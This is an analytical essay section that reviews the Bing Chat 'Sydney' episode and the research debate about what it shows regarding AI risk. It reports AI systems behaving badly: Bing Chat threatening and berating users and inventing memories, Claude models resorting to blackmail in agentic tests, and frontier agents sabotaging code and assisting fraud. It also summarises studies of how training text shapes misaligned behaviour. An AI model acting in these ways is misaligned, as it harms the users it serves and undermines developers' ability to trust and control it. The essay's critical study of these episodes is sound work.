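The difficulty of the fix gives Hubinger's argument some support. Anthropic first trained a model on examples of good conduct in scenarios very similar to the test, and misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When it rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent. It got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. But Anthropic attributed the misbehaviour more to the new setting than to the model's size. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Hubinger co-authored, gives the technical account.

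Agents have kept failing in new ways. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described cases of frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 study of how misalignment changes with scale, found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned and acted, and that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. It predicts that models will cause accidents through erratic behaviour more than they will steadily pursue a bad goal.

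Hubinger's conjecture has therefore held up poorly for the kind of hostility that prompted it. A weaker version, that models put to a new use show faults their earlier training did not cover, has held up better. But the evidence for it comes from AI agents, and Bing Chat adds almost nothing to that evidence.

### Karnofsky on building what nobody understands

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was less worried about the chatbot but more worried about the industry. He did not have access to Bing Chat and relied on tweets and articles. He wrote that it did not "even remotely" seem to pose a risk of global catastrophe. He thought it was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and that the fault might be easy to fix if Branwen was right about the missing training.

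What worried him was that nobody could say for sure. His argument has three premises:

1. A developer trains a model to predict an enormous amount of text and finds out only afterwards how it behaves.
2. Companies are making these models more powerful while knowing very little about what happens inside them.
3. Unless attitudes and market pressures change, companies will rush far more powerful models to customers in the same way.

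It follows that a company could one day release a dangerous system without knowing that it was dangerous.

Bing Chat is good evidence for the first premise, since Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the unit responsible, called the behaviour a genuine surprise. However, Karnofsky may have mistaken Microsoft's silence for ignorance. He wrote that there had been no clear explanation, but Parakhin soon described a specific fault in the speaker labels, and engineers often understand more than their employer publishes. This objection is limited, because the fault cannot explain a threat in the first reply of a conversation, and it is still unclear how much each proposed cause contributed.

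One could also fairly object that people can safely use many things they do not understand, as long as they test them well. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for generations without knowing quite how they worked, because they could observe the effects and adjust the dose. But Microsoft's tests had missed the problem with Bing Chat.

The second premise describes the whole industry and the third is a forecast, so a single episode can illustrate them but not establish them. Karnofsky also predicted that Bing Chat would become less weird, and warned that this "might even provide false reassurance". It became less weird within days. Anthropic later encountered this kind of false reassurance with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on artificial scenarios resembling a blackmail test, the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved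 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

### Did competition make Microsoft ship too early?

Zvi described the launch as "get this out the door first no matter what it takes", drawing on Branwen's guess that Microsoft's leaders had set a hard deadline to beat Google's chatbot. ChatGPT had been public for barely two and a half months, which Branwen thought was too little time to build a whole RLHF process and fit it into Bing.

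Microsoft was clearly in a hurry. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." But Microsoft had more time than Branwen's timetable allowed. OpenAI had shared the model in summer 2022, about half a year before the launch, and testers began attacking it late that summer.

More time would have helped only if Microsoft had used it differently. A single tester could have held 29 long, bad-tempered conversations in little more than a week, and the complaint from India had been on Microsoft's forum since November. Three more months of tests for bigoted content might have uncovered neither the chatbot's quarrelsome behavior nor the complaint. Competition explains why Microsoft hurried, but it may not explain why nobody tested for quarrels.

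Google was also hurrying and released Bard over the objections of its own reviewers, yet Bard did not become hostile to its users. Companies in a race can also suffer for being careless, as Google did after Bard's telescope error. The episode supports the claim that a race made a bad release more likely, but it does not show that the race was enough to produce Sydney.

### Was it a warning shot?

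In this debate, a warning shot is a fairly harmless failure that shows a serious one is possible. *Bing’s threats are a warning shot* argued in 2023 that the episode was one. It said that a leading technology company had released a powerful tool with no idea how it would respond, and that researchers had already found that language models seek power and can be deceptive, traits that tend to increase with capability. It concluded that companies should slow down while mistakes still did little harm, since current models were the weakest and most manageable that anyone would ever deal with.

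*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a forum post labelled "mostly speculative", put more weight on the social effect. It argued that if somebody with no reputation to lose panics in public, it may become respectable for others to worry. One of its reasons for alarm was that Microsoft had probably not created Sydney's character on purpose. In 2026 Parakhin said his team had deliberately given the chatbot a slight edge, which weakens that reason.

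Branwen, who was as critical of Microsoft as anyone, argued that people call an event a warning shot only if they already accept the danger. By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone else can call the same event a minor bug with an easy patch. The reception of Bing Chat largely supports his argument, although Zvi noticed that some people who had never worried about AI before were now "freaking out".

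The episode was also a misleading guide to later problems with chatbots. Bing Chat was hostile to users, whereas the later lawsuits over suicides allege that chatbots went along with vulnerable users. In one simulated conversation that Lu and colleagues report, a traumatised user talked of leaving society, and Qwen replied that it would "walk with you there".

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which they did not do. The letter described a race to build digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". That is close to Karnofsky's complaint, and many signatories must have known about Sydney, but the letter does not mention Bing Chat. The more obvious trigger is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 eight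 days earlier, since the letter used that model as its threshold.

An effect on policy is even harder to find. Officials do not appear to have cited Bing Chat to justify any law or regulation. Lawmakers were hearing about ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bard in the same few months, so any separate influence from Bing Chat would be hard to detect. The documented responses are Microsoft's own changes to its product.

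### Did users provoke it?

Many of the famous replies followed deliberate provocation, as Microsoft said at the time. Roose had asked Bing Chat about its shadow self, and Thompson had asked it about revenge. In one of Hubinger's examples, Bing Chat told its user they were a rude liar and not a real person. Zvi pointed out that the user does seem to have been lying, since they claimed to be a specific other person with superpowers, and that they were rather hostile about it.

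The sceptics can also point out that the public examples were selected. People posted strange conversations, and Hubinger chose the most striking of those. He included only cases with screenshots, which guards somewhat against made-up conversations but not against this selection. His list shows what Bing Chat could do, but it can't be used to estimate how often it did it.

These objections don't explain every case. The *Avatar* quarrel began with a request for cinema times. Another user on Hubinger's list wanted a translation and had removed a mention of the chatbot from the text beforehand. Bing Chat found the original online, refused to translate it, and protested that it was not sick or violent and that the user was hurting its feelings. In another conversation, it claimed that the user had said they had no friends and no purpose in life, and it stood by this claim when it turned out that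 the user had not said so.

Provocation is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because a search engine has to serve people who are angry, rude or testing it. Microsoft could fairly say that most people would never see such replies, but a chatbot still shouldn't threaten users for asking rude questions.

### Was it just poor product work?

A second group of sceptics thinks the episode can be explained without a theory of alignment. They argue that Microsoft took an unfinished model, gave it faulty labels and an irritable personality, and let it access articles about itself. In their view, most of the trouble stopped once the company did the work it should have done earlier. Karnofsky, who was not a sceptic about AI risk, had expected a similar outcome.

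Arvind Narayanan told the Associated Press, in a passage that Zvi quotes, that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic replies, so it was "utterly bizarre" of Microsoft to remove the guardrails. He also called it disingenuous of the company to present the failures as a matter of tone. Narayanan was right that another company already had a chatbot without this fault, which makes Sydney look more like negligence than an unsolved scientific problem. However, Microsoft may not have removed any guardrails, if its early copy of GPT-4 never had them.

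The evidence mostly supports these sceptics. "Soon fixed" is a little generous, because part of the early fix was to end conversations, and a year later Copilot was again giving some users cruel replies. One can also accept the sceptics' whole diagnosis and still call the episode an alignment failure, since alignment means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend, and skipped training and careless labels are ways of failing at that. The real disagreement is over whether good product work will be enough for much more capable systems, which the Bing Chat episode can't settle.

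### Do the replies reveal what Sydney wanted?

A model that writes "I want to be alive" has produced a likely continuation of the text before it, and it need not want anything. Zvi made this point about the many users who asked Bing Chat how it felt. The conversations themselves contain good evidence for it, because the chatbot was just as fluent about things that were plainly invented:

- Roose asked for the names of junior staff who had worked on it. It praised Alice, Bob and Carol, then supplied the surnames Smith, Jones and Lee.
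- It told a user called Adam that it remembered him, and summarised their conversations at Halloween, Veterans Day and Christmas. He could not have had any of them.
- It told another user that it ranked 23rd on a leaderboard of Bing chatbots, with a quality score of 9,876.

If its colleagues, memories and scores were fiction, there is little reason to treat its wishes as fact.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) show how to keep some of the ordinary language about wishes without making that mistake. Like Shanahan and colleagues, they distinguish the model from the character it plays. It may be unjustified to say that the model has goals, but readers often say that characters in novels have goals, and this helps them guess what a character will do next. In Roose's conversation, for example, someone who thought of Sydney as a character obsessed with love would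 have correctly predicted that it would return to the subject after he asked about films.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a private thought about its secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it very implausible that the model's later training had rewarded such a goal, so the model probably produced one that fit the character it was portraying. They leave open whether a model might also have some agency of its own, apart from any character.

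The sceptics have the stronger argument about Sydney's wishes, but it gives no reason to expect that role-played threats will remain only text once a model can act. Bing Chat could only search and talk, whereas an agent that continues a story about a cornered machine may send the blackmail message. The Next Web (2026) explained Claude's behaviour in the blackmail tests as a pattern from its training data that matched the situation, which would not require real goals. That may well be right, but an engineer who received the threat would not have been much better off.

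### Did Sydney shape later models?

Branwen predicted in 2023 that every article, tweet and screenshot about Sydney would end up in the training data of future models and give them a character to imitate. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) states as fact that this has happened. The claim could mean that newer models know enough about Sydney to play the part on request, or that the coverage makes them behave like Sydney without being asked.

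Newer models can almost certainly imitate Sydney. Milička and Bednářová had 12 models write fables about pairs of animals, some with a hidden message about humans and AI. The models wrote 4,536 texts in all, with either no system prompt, the leaked Bing prompt, or the prompt "You are Sydney". In one fable, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the role of Sydney used the near-identical parallel sentences typical of Bing Chat.

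A single fable is weak evidence, and Milička and Bednářová leave the systematic comparison to others. They also had no control prompt such as "You are Emily", so a difference between the personas could come from giving the model any name at all. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet received the leaked Bing prompt, it said it was Claude but still wrote the fable, which does not suggest that a latent Sydney persona was ready to replace its own.

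Testing the second meaning requires an experiment on training itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. They varied only the training text about AI, then asked each version to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The synthetic documents they added covered the situations in only some of the questions. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before any chatbot training.

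| Text used in training | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over to other questions. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so the result does not show that hostile stories were the cause. The good examples had a far larger effect than either.

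The added documents also made up about 1 percent of the training text, or 5 billion tokens in the main stage. Roose's transcript is about 10,000 words long, perhaps 13,000 tokens, so matching that amount would take about 385,000 copies, and leading models train on much more text than these models did. A model can pick up a name or a manner from far fewer examples, but a general shift in its behavior from so few is harder to believe.

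After chatbot training, however, the version that had read about bad behaviour throughout its earlier training chose the bad action less often than the version trained on ordinary web text. The harm lasted only when the researchers added the documents late. Marks and colleagues leave out this condition when they cite the study for the general claim that such text makes the finished assistant worse.

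Anthropic has made the boldest claim about a commercial model. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blamed Claude's blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Its published experiments support a narrower claim. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its later training on a small model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly, and the company concluded that most of it came from the original model. This points to the training text but doesn't identify which text. Anthropic also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI, but that doesn't show that portrayals of evil AI caused the blackmail. Sydney would in any case be a tiny part of those portrayals, which include HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

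The latest evidence suggests that such influences are easy to override. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching trading ships, then on 8,192 sample decisions in which obeying the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the samples with ones that favoured money, the figure fell to 13 percent.

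The two versions of the model still mentioned and endorsed the charter about equally often. This supports the sceptics in the previous section, because what a model wrote about its motives was a poor guide to what it did. The result also weakens the hope that uplifting stories alone will keep a model well behaved. It suggests that a company's own training would normally outweigh whatever a model had absorbed from old news reports about Sydney. The bitter reply about Roose from a version of Llama 3 remains the best counterexample, though it is only an anecdote.

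### How researchers cite the episode now

Recent research mostly uses Sydney as an opening illustration, and these short accounts contain some errors. The most common is that Bing Chat invented Sydney, which was actually Microsoft's own code name and had been made public by the leaked system prompt before Roose's conversation. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 post on persona vectors that the chatbot "adopted an alter-ego" of that name, and *Bing's threats are a warning shot* had used almost the same words in 2023.

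Venom, the persona that could fairly be called an alter ego, came from Thompson's conversation. According to Zvi, Bloomberg described Roose's chatbot as having a shadow self called Venom, which confuses Roose's conversation with Thompson's.

Milička and Bednářová write that the original Sydney ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, although Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that it was an early GPT-4. Their reference list dates both Hubinger's post and Deepa Gupta's complaint from India to 2024, perhaps because they consulted them that year. Hubinger's post is from February 2023, and Gupta's complaint is from November 2022. The wrong date for the complaint matters more, because a reader who relied on it would not know that Gupta complained before the launch.

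Quotations without context mislead readers most. *Bing's threats are a warning shot* lists "I want to be alive" among Bing Chat's genuine replies, as many later accounts do, but omits Roose's request for a shadow self.
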